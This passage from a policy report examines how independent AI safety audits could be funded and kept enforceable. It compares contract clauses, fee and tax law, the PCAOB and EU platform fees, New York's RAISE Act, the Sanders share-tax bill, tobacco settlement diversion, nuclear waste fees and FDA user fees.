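3. Inspection. The administrator may send an independent accountant to check the revenue figures once a year. The developer will keep its records for at least three years after each payment.
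4. Arbitration. Either side may take a dispute to a named arbitration body, which will decide within 60 days and publish the result without trade secrets. Meanwhile, the developer will pay whatever it does not dispute and place the rest with a neutral holder.
5. Changes. Neither side may amend or end the agreement early without the guardian's written consent. Whoever wants a change must publish the proposal 21 days before the guardian decides.
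6. Sale. The developer will not sell its AI business, or move its models to another company, unless the new owner first takes on this agreement.
7. Insolvency. The developer will keep one year's expected payments in an irrevocable trust. If it stops paying or becomes insolvent, the trustee will release the money to the administrator for audits.

The guardian's consent is needed because two parties to a contract can normally change it whenever they both agree. An administrator afraid of losing a developer altogether might accept half the money, and auditors would have no say. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI already has to approve some changes at the business, but a consent right offers little protection when nearly the same people are on both sides. The guardian should also have the right to sue, in case the administrator is reluctant to.

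The administrator must also give something in return for the money, so that a court treats the agreement as a contract rather than a promised gift. Arranging audits that the developer can show to customers and regulators would normally be enough.

The draft fixes only the purpose and the payments and leaves the methods open. This addresses an objection that a developer could reasonably raise, that it cannot foresee what audits it will need in five years. A fixed end date also gives the developer a way to leave without breaking its word, as it did for the clothing brands.

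Suppose a developer with $20 billion of yearly revenue signs a five-year commitment to pay 0.05% of its revenue, with a minimum of $2 million a year, and stops paying after two years. If its revenue had stayed the same, it would have owed about $10 million in each of the remaining three years. The trustee releases the $10 million reserve, so the auditors can continue for a year. In arbitration, the administrator can collect the $6 million of minimum payments without proving anything about future sales. To recover the other $24 million, it would have to show what the developer's revenue was or would have been, so its right to inspect the accounts has to continue after a breach.

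Bankruptcy is harder to plan for, because an American bankruptcy court can let a company abandon a contract and sell its business without it, so the sale clause might not bind the buyer. When the chatbot company Character.AI went through bankruptcy in 2026, attorneys general from more than 20 states joined the proceedings to ask for protections for children and private conversations in any sale, according to WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). An audit fund would have to make its own request, with much less political support.

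If the request failed, the administrator would join the other unsecured creditors. If they were paid ten cents on the dollar, it would receive $3 million on its $30 million claim. The creditors normally couldn't reach the $10 million in the trust, but a court might take some of it back if the developer was already insolvent when it paid the money in. The developer should therefore fund the reserve on the day it signs, while it can still easily pay its other debts.

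## Can a government fee on AI revenue be enforced?

Unlike a contract, a statute can bind every developer that meets its definitions, including those that would refuse to sign or renew an agreement. But governments also lose in court, often because an agency charged companies under a power it did not have or skipped a step the law required. Whether a charge on AI revenue survives a legal challenge depends partly on whether judges treat it as a fee, a levy or a tax.

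### Fee, levy or tax

Judges look at what the payer of a charge gets for its money and how the government set the amount. They give little weight to what the legislature calls the charge.

A general 1952 law lets American agencies charge a fee for a service to the payer, such as a licence or an inspection, without new legislation. But that law does not cover work that mainly benefits other people. In 1974 the Supreme Court stopped the Federal Communications Commission from using it to recover the whole cost of regulating cable television from cable companies, because part of the benefit went to the public. Safety audits also benefit the public. If an auditor finds that a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits at least as much as the developer. An agency would therefore probably need a new statute to charge for the audit.

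Congress has to authorise a levy on a whole class of companies, but it has wide freedom in designing it. In the 1980s it told the Secretary of Transportation to charge pipeline operators for the government's pipeline safety programme. The Secretary could divide the cost among them according to length of pipe, volume or revenue, and the total could not exceed 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the work. One operator argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the charge in 1989. It held that even if the charge was a tax, Congress had given the Secretary enough guidance.

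American telephone companies pay a levy that is even closer to an audit fund. They contribute a percentage of certain revenue to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit estimates the programmes' costs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set a new percentage every quarter. Opponents claimed that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax and that the FCC had passed it to a private body. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, finding that Congress had limited the FCC to raising what the programmes needed and that the FCC still made the final decisions. A compulsory audit fund could likewise combine a share of revenue, a private administrator and a purpose written into law.

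A legislature can set a tax at whatever rate it likes, but it must follow stricter rules for taxes than for fees. Bills to raise general revenue must start in the House of Representatives, while bills that impose a charge to fund a particular programme usually need not. Congress must divide a direct tax on property among the states in proportion to their population, which makes such a tax almost impossible to design. Congress also cannot tax exports.

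The distinction between a fee and a tax matters even more in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A new state tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. The state constitution exempts charges that cover the reasonable cost of licences, inspections and audits, but the state has to prove that a charge raises no more than necessary and divides the cost fairly. A levy of 1% of revenue would probably fail that test because it would raise far more than auditors could spend. The European Union also has a reason to keep its charges close to cost, because EU tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state.

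### How American companies fund the overseer of auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board's accounting support fee pays for its inspections, standards and investigations but not for the audits themselves, so under a similar fee for AI, someone else would still have to pay evaluators such as Accenture or Apollo Research.

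The board starts from its budget and works backwards. Under Section 109 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it subtracts the registration and annual fees it collects from accounting firms and charges the rest to listed companies, brokers and dealers. Each listed company's share is its average market value over the previous year, divided by the total for all the companies that pay:

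company's fee = amount due from companies × (its market value ÷ total market value)

For 2026, companies owed $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026), so a company with 1% of the total market value would owe about $2.8 million. Brokers and dealers owed another $25.7 million.

PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* exempts companies worth $75 million or less from the fee. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and the board counts a tenth of their value, presumably because their accounts are simpler to audit. A company that thinks the board misclassified it or made an arithmetic error has 60 days to ask for a correction. Any correction leaves other companies' bills unchanged.

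Two rules limit how much the board can profit from its powers. It cannot collect more in fees than its recoverable costs, and it must hold any surplus in escrow to reduce the next year's fee. It also cannot keep the fines it imposes on auditors, because the law reserves that money for accounting scholarships. An AI overseer that kept its fines would have a financial reason to find violations.

If a company doesn't pay, the steps are simple:

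1. The bill falls due 30 days after the board sends it, and interest then runs at 6% a year.
2. After 60 days the board may send a second bill by certified mail.
3. After 90 days it may report the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paying the fee is a duty under federal securities law, so the company is by then breaking that law.

The interest is a weak deterrent, because a company that paid a $2.8 million bill two months late would owe only about $28,000 in interest. A stronger sanction is that the company's auditor must not sign an unqualified opinion (one without reservations) while the fee is overdue. The auditor can make one exception, of up to 15 business days, if the company needs the opinion for an official filing. A listed company that cannot file audited accounts may eventually lose its listing, which would cost it far more than the fee.

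An AI law could copy this sanction, but it should stop auditors only from certifying a developer that owes money and let them publish unfavourable findings at any time. Withholding a financial audit hurts a company because investors want it, whereas a developer whose model has done badly in a safety audit might prefer that the auditor not report.

### Who controls the board's budget?

The board's budget takes most of a year to approve. For 2026, the board sent the SEC an outline in March 2025 and a preliminary budget later in the year. The SEC replied in November, the board adopted a final version in December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The companies that pay the fee have no vote on the budget, which protects the board from their influence.

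The PCAOB has less protection from the SEC, which approves its budget. The 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the fee fell by 18.4% to $306 million. Board members took a 42% pay cut and the chair a 52% cut, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026). The chair had earned $672,676 a year since 2009. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* gives the chair's expected new salary as about $323,000 and describes the cuts as unsurprising, given what SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said he wanted.

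King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that Atkins argued the board has to be careful with the fee because it "functions as a tax" on public companies. He has a point, since a company cannot refuse to pay and receives no service of its own in return. Cutting pay at the board may also be good value for the people who fund it. But the episode shows that a levy can protect an overseer from the industry while leaving it dependent on whoever approves its budget. An administration that disliked safety audits could shrink an AI fund in the same way without changing the law. Congress could make this harder by fixing a minimum budget for several years at a time.

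Even the fee's legal status does not fully protect the money. Under the Act the fee is not public money, and the board does not need a yearly appropriation from Congress. The White House budget office still subjects it to sequestration, the automatic spending cuts that Congress introduced in 2011. For 2026 the board had to hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7% of its budget. It got back the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025, so in practice the cut mostly delays the money by a year, though even a delay could cause problems for a small fund with no reserves.

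Opponents have also tried to abolish the board. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on firing its members but left the board and its fee in place. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have closed the board and given its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, decided that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill, not because of political support for the board.

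### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The EU charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal and harmful content. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them mainly according to each service's monthly users in the EU. It also applies a ceiling:

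provider's fee = the smaller of (its share of the costs) and (0.05% × its worldwide net income for the previous year)

The fee is capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, though Insurance Journal (2025) describes that figure as the fee itself. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). A company would need only €22 billion of net income for the cap to allow a fee of that size.

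A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this leaves others to pay "a larger and disproportionate amount", according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025). Suppose three platforms have equal numbers of users and together cost €30 million to supervise, so each should pay €10 million. If one makes a loss, the other two would have to pay €15 million each to cover the cost, which the ceiling would allow only if each had earned at least €30 billion.

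A ceiling based on profit would work badly for an AI audit levy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large net losses, so they would have paid nothing, while Google would have paid because it earns profits from advertising. A ceiling based on revenue would still protect small companies without exempting the biggest AI developers.

### What Meta and TikTok won

Meta and TikTok each challenged their fees for 2023. The Commission had applied one method to every platform, using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It had not relied on the platforms' own user numbers because the platforms had counted users in different ways and some claimed their figures were confidential. It explained the method in an annex to the decision it sent each company.

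One of TikTok's objections was that the Commission should have used the user numbers that platforms report for other purposes under the same law, and asked for more information if it doubted them. The EU General Court rejected that argument in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The fee depends on how many users a service has relative to the others, so consistency between services matters more than the exact count for any one service. The law also allowed the Commission to use any information available to it.

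The Commission lost because it put its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal document. EU law distinguishes a delegated act, which fills in the details of a law, from an implementing decision, which applies the law to a particular case. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act, and either the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, can object to it. The Commission had adopted a delegated act with a formula for the fee, but it left out how to count users and attached that method to the implementing decisions that billed each company. The judges considered the method an essential part of the calculation, so they required it to be in a delegated act, subject to that scrutiny.

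On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the court kept the decisions' effects in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, because it had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. The Commission could use that time to put the method into a delegated act and issue new decisions. The losing side had two months and ten days to appeal. If nobody appealed, the judgments became final around 20 November 2025, and the Commission's deadline was about a year later.

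The platforms therefore won on procedure but still owed the fee. A less generous court could have ordered immediate refunds, which a small audit fund could struggle to pay. An AI levy would depend on measurements at least as open to dispute as user numbers. If a regulator charged developers by the token, for example, it would have to decide whether to count reasoning tokens that customers never see. It should settle such questions in the formal rule before sending the first bill.

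### The government's share of Nvidia's sales

The US government made almost none of these legal preparations when it tried to take a share of AI chip revenue. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips to China in exchange for export licenses. President Trump presented this as a deal he had negotiated. No statute set the percentage, defined the revenue or named a use for the money.

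Lawyers quickly objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government from charging a fee to consider an export licence application. The administration could reply that the companies agreed to pay, but the payment is not very voluntary if a company needs a licence and can get one only by paying.

The government would also struggle to call the 15% a fee for a service. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that exporters did not have to pay a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125% of their cargo's value. The charge was a tax because the value of a ship's cargo does not determine how much the ship uses a harbour. Nvidia's payment had even less to do with the cost of processing a licence. An audit levy set as a flat percentage of revenue will also look like a tax unless the law ties the total to the cost of the audits.

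A legally weak fee can last for a while if nobody with standing wants to challenge it. Nvidia preferred selling chips and giving up 15% of the revenue to selling none. Later that August, however, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more but had not published any regulation requiring it. An auditor could not plan its budget around money that the government might be unable to collect.

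In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the government received 25%. The following month the administration put this on a firmer legal basis by imposing a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and similar chips, under a 1962 trade law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. The tariff could apply to chips bound for China because they would pass through the United States for testing after leaving the factory in Taiwan. A duty on imports avoids the most obvious constitutional problem, although a challenger could argue that it really targets the later export.

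The change also turned a private bargain into a published charge that customs officers know how to collect. But customs duties go to the Treasury, and neither version reserved money for testing AI systems.

### New York's charge on large developers

New York's charge has a better legal basis. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act sets up an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it.

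The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) charges companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that took in more than $500 million the year before, including their affiliates' revenue. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the direct and indirect costs of administering the law.

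The method for dividing the cost is much less clear. The department must charge developers "in pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers qualified, equal shares would be $1 million each. If shares were proportional to revenue, a developer with half of the group's revenue would owe $2.5 million. The office could settle the question under its general power to make rules. It would be wise to do so before any bills are sent, since the European Commission lost its case over a similar gap.

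The penalty for not paying may also be weak. After a hearing, the office may charge a late payer "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that a developer owing $1 million must pay another $1 million as a penalty, or only that it must pay the original $1 million, in which case it loses nothing by waiting. The Act separately allows a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure or correct false information, but not for unpaid assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for other failures, such as not reporting a serious incident.

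The ban on operating without paying could be a much stronger sanction, because a developer would not want to withdraw from New York over a few million dollars. But the section on penalties does not mention shutting down a model, and a court might hesitate to order it over an unpaid bill. The legislature could have avoided this doubt by expressly allowing the office to suspend a developer's registration.

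None of the money will pay for outside audits. An early version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and legislators removed it before the governor signed the bill, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers must now describe how they use third parties, but they don't have to hire any. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, similarly sets up a way to approve independent verification organizations but doesn't require developers to use them, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. Legislators seem to find it easier to fund a government office or license auditors than to make companies pay for audits.

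The federal government could also block a state levy. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override them. To win in court, the task force would need to show that New York had broken an existing federal rule, but Congress could cancel the levy with a new law even if New York had broken none.

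### Senator Sanders's tax on AI companies

Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, has proposed a far larger charge. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make AI companies pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50% of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Whenever it later issued more shares, including to its staff, it would owe the government an equal number.

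The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company would count as providing AI services if it develops, distributes or sells a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The bill would reach chipmakers and cloud providers as well as frontier developers.

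Collecting shares avoids many of the arguments about revenue. Shares are easy to count, so nobody would have to decide whether to deduct a reseller's commission or how to value computing credits. The bill takes an even more drastic approach to companies that also sell other things, giving them 90 days to separate their AI business, which would then be taxed. Google, for example, would have to break itself up, which would prevent it from disputing how much of its revenue came from AI.

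The penalties are large enough to matter. If a company handed over too few shares, the government would calculate a penalty as if it were entitled to 60% instead of 50%. The company with 100 million shares would need to issue 150 million new ones to reach 60%, so underpaying would increase what it owed by at least 50 million shares. Failing to file a return would add a comparatively trivial $1 million.

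The money would go into a fund, and Congress could appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. If the fund held $600 billion of shares, that would be about $30 billion a year. The bill would direct this money toward payments to the American people and toward supporting a decent standard of living, including health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. It does not mention audits. A court would be unlikely to stop Congress from spending some of the money on safety, but audits would have to compete with these other uses for funding.

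The fund might do more for auditing through its votes. A seven-person commission, with public safety as one of its goals, would vote the shares and put representatives on companies' boards. Those representatives could press a developer to pay for independent audits from its ordinary budget. But a government that owned half of every AI company would lose money whenever a harsh audit lowered a company's share price. Government examiners, who already face political pressure, would then have another reason to be lenient.

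The bill is at an early stage, and its published text had no number and named no committee. Since it would raise general revenue, the House would have to originate it or the Senate would have to attach it to a House bill. Companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. They could argue that taking half of a company is a direct tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population, or a seizure that requires compensation. Sanders calls it an excise tax, which is a tax on an activity, but a judge might disagree because the amount depends on who owns the company rather than how much AI work it does. A levy of a few million dollars tied to the cost of audits would raise much easier questions.

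### Designing an audit levy

If Congress wanted a levy to fund $60 million of audits a year, the safest course would be to write the purpose, the class of payers and the base into the statute, and to cap the total at the cost of the audits plus a modest reserve. The administrator could then calculate each developer's bill as the accounting board does, but use AI revenue instead of market value. The board can use market value because every company it charges is listed, but that measure would leave out private developers. As in a contract, the law should also set a minimum payment for developers with little revenue.

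Dividing a budget is also legally safer than charging a fixed percentage of revenue. The SEC, for example, recovers its costs through a small charge on sales of listed shares and stock options. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework*, the SEC cannot adjust the rate often enough to avoid collecting too much or too little. The charge also misses other markets that the SEC regulates, so some investors pay for the supervision of others. AI revenue is even harder to predict than share trading. If developers earned twice as much as Congress expected, a fixed percentage would collect twice the cost of the audits, and a developer could argue in court that the charge had become a tax.

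The penalty for late payment needs as much attention as the fee formula. The table applies four existing or proposed penalties to a developer that owes $30 million and pays a year after receiving the bill.

| Source of the penalty | How it would work here | Extra cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting support fee | 6% interest after the first 30 days | About $1.7 million |
| FRONTIER Act registration fee | $10,000 a day | Up to $3.7 million |
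| RAISE Act | An amount equal to the debt | $30 million or nothing, depending on the reading |
| Sanders bill | At least half as much again | At least $15 million |

If the developer expected to earn 15% a year by investing in its own business, keeping the $30 million for a year would be worth $4.5 million to it. Under the first two penalties, withholding the money would then amount to taking a cheap loan from the audit fund. The accounting board can charge low interest because a company that doesn't pay also risks losing its clean audit opinion. An AI law could charge double the unpaid amount and bar the developer from releasing new models until it had paid. The law would also need a quick appeals process for genuine disputes.

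## Does the money reach the audits?

A developer can pay its full share on time without adding anything to the checks on its models. Suppose it pays $10 million into an audit fund. If the fund's managers spend $4 million of that on conferences, they have diverted money meant for audits. If they spend all $10 million on auditors who merely rerun the developer's own tests, the audits will be poor even though the accounts are in order.

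Replacement is harder to notice, because nobody misspends anything. Say the developer was already spending $8 million a year on outside evaluators and cuts that to $1 million after joining the fund. The fund spends its $10 million on proper audits, but total spending has risen only from $8 million to $11 million. The other $7 million has in effect gone back to the developer.

That counts as a failure if the fund's founders wanted more auditing, because they got less than a third of what they paid for. But if they mainly wanted to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, moving $7 million to auditors the fund chose is real progress. The founders should decide which they want before they write rules about what a developer may cut.

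Even the $3 million is uncertain, because the proper comparison is with what the developer would have spent without the fund. If the developer was growing quickly and would have spent $12 million on evaluators anyway, the fund has reduced spending on audits by $1 million. The fund can also replace philanthropic money if philanthropists see it and move their grants elsewhere.

### Tobacco money and state budgets

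In 1998 four large American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to reimburse them for treating smokers. The states received $52.6 billion from fiscal 2000 to 2005, according to *Tobacco Settlement* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. That included $16 billion that some states raised by selling bonds against future payments. The states allocated 3.5% to tobacco control, such as helping people quit, and 22.9% to covering budget shortfalls.

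The states broke no rule by doing this, because the settlement did not restrict how they could spend the money. Relias Media's *Up in smoke* reports that the national association of state legislatures made the same point when campaigners complained. People who expected the settlement to pay for prevention therefore had no written commitment to rely on. The largest share of the money, 30%, went to health care, the subject of the lawsuits. The 3.5% leaves out tobacco control that states paid for in other ways, as California and Arizona did with cigarette taxes.

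Tobacco prevention did worse when state budgets were short. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2001) found that states allocated about 7% of the payments to tobacco control in the first two years, when most expected budget surpluses. In fiscal 2004, states used 44% of that year's settlement money to cover shortfalls. Prevention funding is still low. *Broken Promises to Our Children*, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which wants states to spend more, puts state spending on prevention and quitting at $728.6 million in fiscal 2026. That is 22% of the level recommended by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and 3.4% of what states collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes combined.

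By 2001, 36 states had set up dedicated funds for settlement money, and 16 had passed laws requiring that the money add to existing funding instead of replacing it. But only about 35% of that year's payments went into the dedicated funds. Most states that put settlement money into their general funds could not tell GAO what it had paid for.

A dedicated fund can also lose its money later. Ohio created a tobacco-prevention endowment in 2000 and kept it outside the state treasury. In 2008 the legislature withdrew $230 million of the endowment's $264 million, according to The Ohio Channel's *Did Legislature Violate Constitution in Diverting Proceeds of Tobacco Use Prevention Fund*. The Ohio Osteopathic Association's *Ohio Supreme Court Upholds Tobacco Fund Diversion* explains that the legislature also abolished the foundation that ran the endowment and put most of the money towards job creation.

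The trustees sued. The trial court found that the endowment was an irrevocable trust, but an appeals court disagreed, and in December 2010 the Supreme Court of Ohio upheld the laws that had moved the money (Supreme Court of Ohio, 2010). A legislature that creates an audit fund by ordinary statute can probably empty it the same way. A private trust is safer in this respect because a developer cannot pass a law to take its money back.

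Montana has done better. In 2002, 65% of its voters approved an initiative giving 32% of the settlement money to tobacco prevention, and figures from the Montana Legislature show the share was still 32% in fiscal 2024. A voter-approved percentage seems harder to divert than a savings fund. But the state's tobacco funds also support home visits and hospital data collection, so an earmark's uses may widen even if the percentage stays the same.

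### Fees for a repository that nobody built

The owners of American nuclear plants used to pay the government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to dispose of their waste. The government was supposed to open a permanent disposal site by 1998. It spent about $7 billion, but the Obama administration cut off funding for the planned site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Court orders halt to nuclear waste fees*. The owners kept paying about $750 million a year.

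By November 2013 the Nuclear Waste Fund held $24 billion according to World Nuclear News, or more than $30 billion according to The Texas Tribune (2013). The Texas Tribune also cites an industry estimate that customers had paid in nearly $18 billion, so interest must account for a large part of either balance.

That month a federal appeals court ordered the energy secretary to ask Congress to set the fee to zero. The department was supposed to check whether the fee matched the cost of disposal, but the judges said its estimate covered a range "so large as to be absolutely useless" (*Nuclear Waste Fund Fee Suspended*, 2013). They also thought it unfair to make plants pay for a "hypothetical option", according to Pillsbury, the law firm that represented the industry. The full court refused to rehear the case, The National Law Review reports, and collection stopped in May 2014, according to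 Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund*.

The Treasury could use the cash for general spending while it held the money. This was close to diversion, although nobody had spent the balance on job creation, the way Ohio spent its endowment.

An audit fund could end up in a similar position because there are so few auditors. If developers paid 1% of their revenue, unspent money would soon pile up, and after a few years they could reasonably argue that they were paying for audits nobody could carry out. A fund can avoid this by publishing an annual cost estimate precise enough to set developers' bills, and by collecting less when it cannot spend what it has.

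### Drug-review fees: conditions and deadlines

The fees that drug companies pay towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews have a much better record of being spent as intended. Congress set two conditions to stop the fees from replacing public money. The agency must return the fees to the companies if its ordinary appropriation falls below the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. It must also spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review, which rises with inflation too.

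These conditions protect a minimum amount of public money for drug review but not its share of the total. Spending on drug review has grown much faster than inflation, and fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of it. A similar minimum would offer even less protection in AI, where a developer's revenue can increase sevenfold in a year. A rule against replacement should therefore tie the minimum to the number of major models a developer releases. For example, a developer that spent $8 million on evaluators in a year with four releases would have a minimum of $2 million per release.

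In return for the fees, the agency agrees to performance goals. It aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. A company pays when it applies, whether or not the agency approves the drug. The agency reports its results to Congress each year, so anyone can see whether the money is producing reviews. But the goals measure speed, so meeting them doesn't show that the reviews are good.

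Critics say the arrangement has brought the agency too close to the industry. Companies negotiate the goals with the agency every five years, when the programme is up for renewal, and the agency would lose much of its review staff if the programme lapsed. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. Agency staff disputed the data.

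By contrast, Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2005 that companies withdrew drugs for safety reasons at about the same rate before and after the fees began, although approvals had become faster. Faster approvals also benefited patients who got a useful drug sooner. But withdrawals are a crude measure, because a regulator can become more lenient in ways that never lead to a withdrawal.

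Both findings could be true, because reviewers might rush some decisions near a deadline without raising the overall rate of withdrawals enough to detect. Carpenter's result is also evidence about deadlines more than about who pays, and a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might make the same mistakes. This matters for AI because auditors already work to developers' release dates. An audit fund should set goals for accuracy as well as speed, such as the share of planted faults that its auditors find.

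Kalkar and colleagues cite the drug fees as a model for AI, but those fees pay for a public agency that can block a product from being sold. Their proposed pooled fund would instead pay private auditors, whose findings are only evidence for others to act on.

### Watching the money

The scheme below would let outsiders detect most of these failures. Each item needs a reader who has a reason to check it and a consequence that takes effect without a long dispute.

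| Item | Failure it detects | Who would read it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Diversion | The fund's trustees and accountants | Managers repay what they misused, and a court can remove them |
| Published statement of receipts and payments | Diversion, and replacement if developers also report what they spend on evaluators outside the fund | Legislators, journalists and rival developers | A developer that has cut its other spending below the minimum pays the difference |
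| Yearly financial audit | Diversion hidden by false or missing entries | Whoever approves the fund's budget | No new spending except on audits already under way until the fund corrects its books |
| List of audits commissioned and completed | Poor quality, in the form of late, abandoned or very narrow work | Evaluators, customers and insurers | The auditor gets no final payment and no new work until it delivers |
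| Disclosure of refusals and redactions | Poor quality caused by missing evidence | Regulators and customers | The auditor withdraws any conclusion it cannot support, and the regulator can penalise repeated refusals |
| Reserve for repeat tests | Poor quality that looks acceptable on paper | The body that licenses auditors | The auditor redoes the work at its own expense, or loses its licence |
| Rule for unspent money | Diversion by hoarding or by hurried spending | Developers and the legislature | The next bill falls once the balance passes a limit |

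Only the published statement can show whether a developer has cut its own spending on outside evaluators to offset its payments to the fund, and only if the fund knows what the developer spent before joining. Developers have an obvious reason to understate that figure, because a lower baseline lets them cut more without the cut showing. Each developer's financial auditor should certify two or three years of past spending on outside evaluators before the developer makes its first payment.

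A list of completed audits is easy to misread. If a developer refused 12 of an auditor's 40 requests for records, the list would still show one audit, completed on time. The fund should publish the number of refusals beside each entry, with the developer's reason for each. It should also publish the question the auditor set out to answer, because a developer's customers may assume that an audit of one safeguard covered the whole model.

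Kalkar and colleagues would release money from the reserve for repeat tests only when documented signs of risk or problems with the evidence justify it. But a lenient report may never produce such signs, since a developer has no reason to dispute a finding in its favour. The fund should therefore also recheck a random sample of findings, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The reserve could pay for both kinds of check.

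The rule for unspent money also has to address developers who obstruct audits. If an administrator returned whatever was left at the end of the year, a developer could save money by delaying its own audit until January. The fund should keep the money for any audit the developer delayed, and reduce the next bill only for other savings. A reasonable limit on the money it keeps would be one year's budget, enough to cover a late payment or a large investigation.

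None of this would have protected Ohio's endowment, because the legislature took the money openly. Monitoring can expose a diversion, but somebody still needs the legal power to reverse it. Yearly statements can also come too late, since one might be published 15 months after the first payment it covers. A fund that supports audits of fast-changing models should therefore publish its figures every quarter.

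### What outsiders can check about the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, a research fund that four developers and several donors launched in 2023, gives an idea of how much the public learns about a voluntary fund at its launch. The launch announcement, which OpenAI published, fails most of the seven checks.

An outsider can verify who promised money, who would run the fund and what it was mainly for. The announcement also promised a call for proposals within a few months, with grants expected shortly afterwards, so a reader in late 2024 could have asked whether any grants had been made.

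The money is much harder to follow. The announcement gives a single total of over $10 million without dividing it among the donors. The four companies could have given $8 million of that, an average of $2 million each, or $2 million, an average of $500,000. The announcement also does not specify whether the administrator, the Meridian Institute, would keep the money in a separate account, and it does not promise published accounts or a financial audit.

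It is impossible to tell from the announcement whether the money replaced funding the companies would otherwise have given. Any of them might already have planned grants to the same universities, and none disclosed what it was spending on outside research at the time. The companies' White House commitments might also have led them to spend some of the money on similar work anyway.

A reader can judge quality only by looking at the research itself. The announcement includes no commitment to list grants or to disclose when a developer refuses a researcher access to a model. The second omission matters because a test never tried on the most capable models may not work on them. The announcement also sets aside no money for repeating experiments and has no rule for unspent funds.

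These gaps do not suggest that anyone mishandled the fund. Launch announcements contain less detail than annual reports, and a grant-maker needs fewer controls than a body that audits its own donors. But the companies could easily have added two sentences promising yearly accounts and a list of grants. If an audit fund launched with as little detail, developers' customers would have to trust it just as they already have to trust developers.

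### Standards take years to pay off

Some audit money has to pay for standards, the shared rules about what an auditor checks and what counts as passing. Kalkar and colleagues would not let the people who carry out audits also set these standards. They note that the criteria for judging AI systems are not yet consistent between the states and the federal government.

It is hard to tell whether money for standards is well spent, because the results take so long to arrive. An international standard usually takes about three years to write, enough time for a developer that releases a model every two months to release 18. Delays are also common. In 2023, the European Commission asked standards bodies to write technical standards supporting its AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

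For the first two years, then, a list of completed work would be empty whether the committee was making good progress, stuck in disagreement or spending its budget on travel. A fund would need to look at earlier signs, such as published drafts and the committee's replies to public comments. The best test would be to ask two laboratories to apply a draft method to the same model. If one passes the model and the other fails it, the committee has more work to do.

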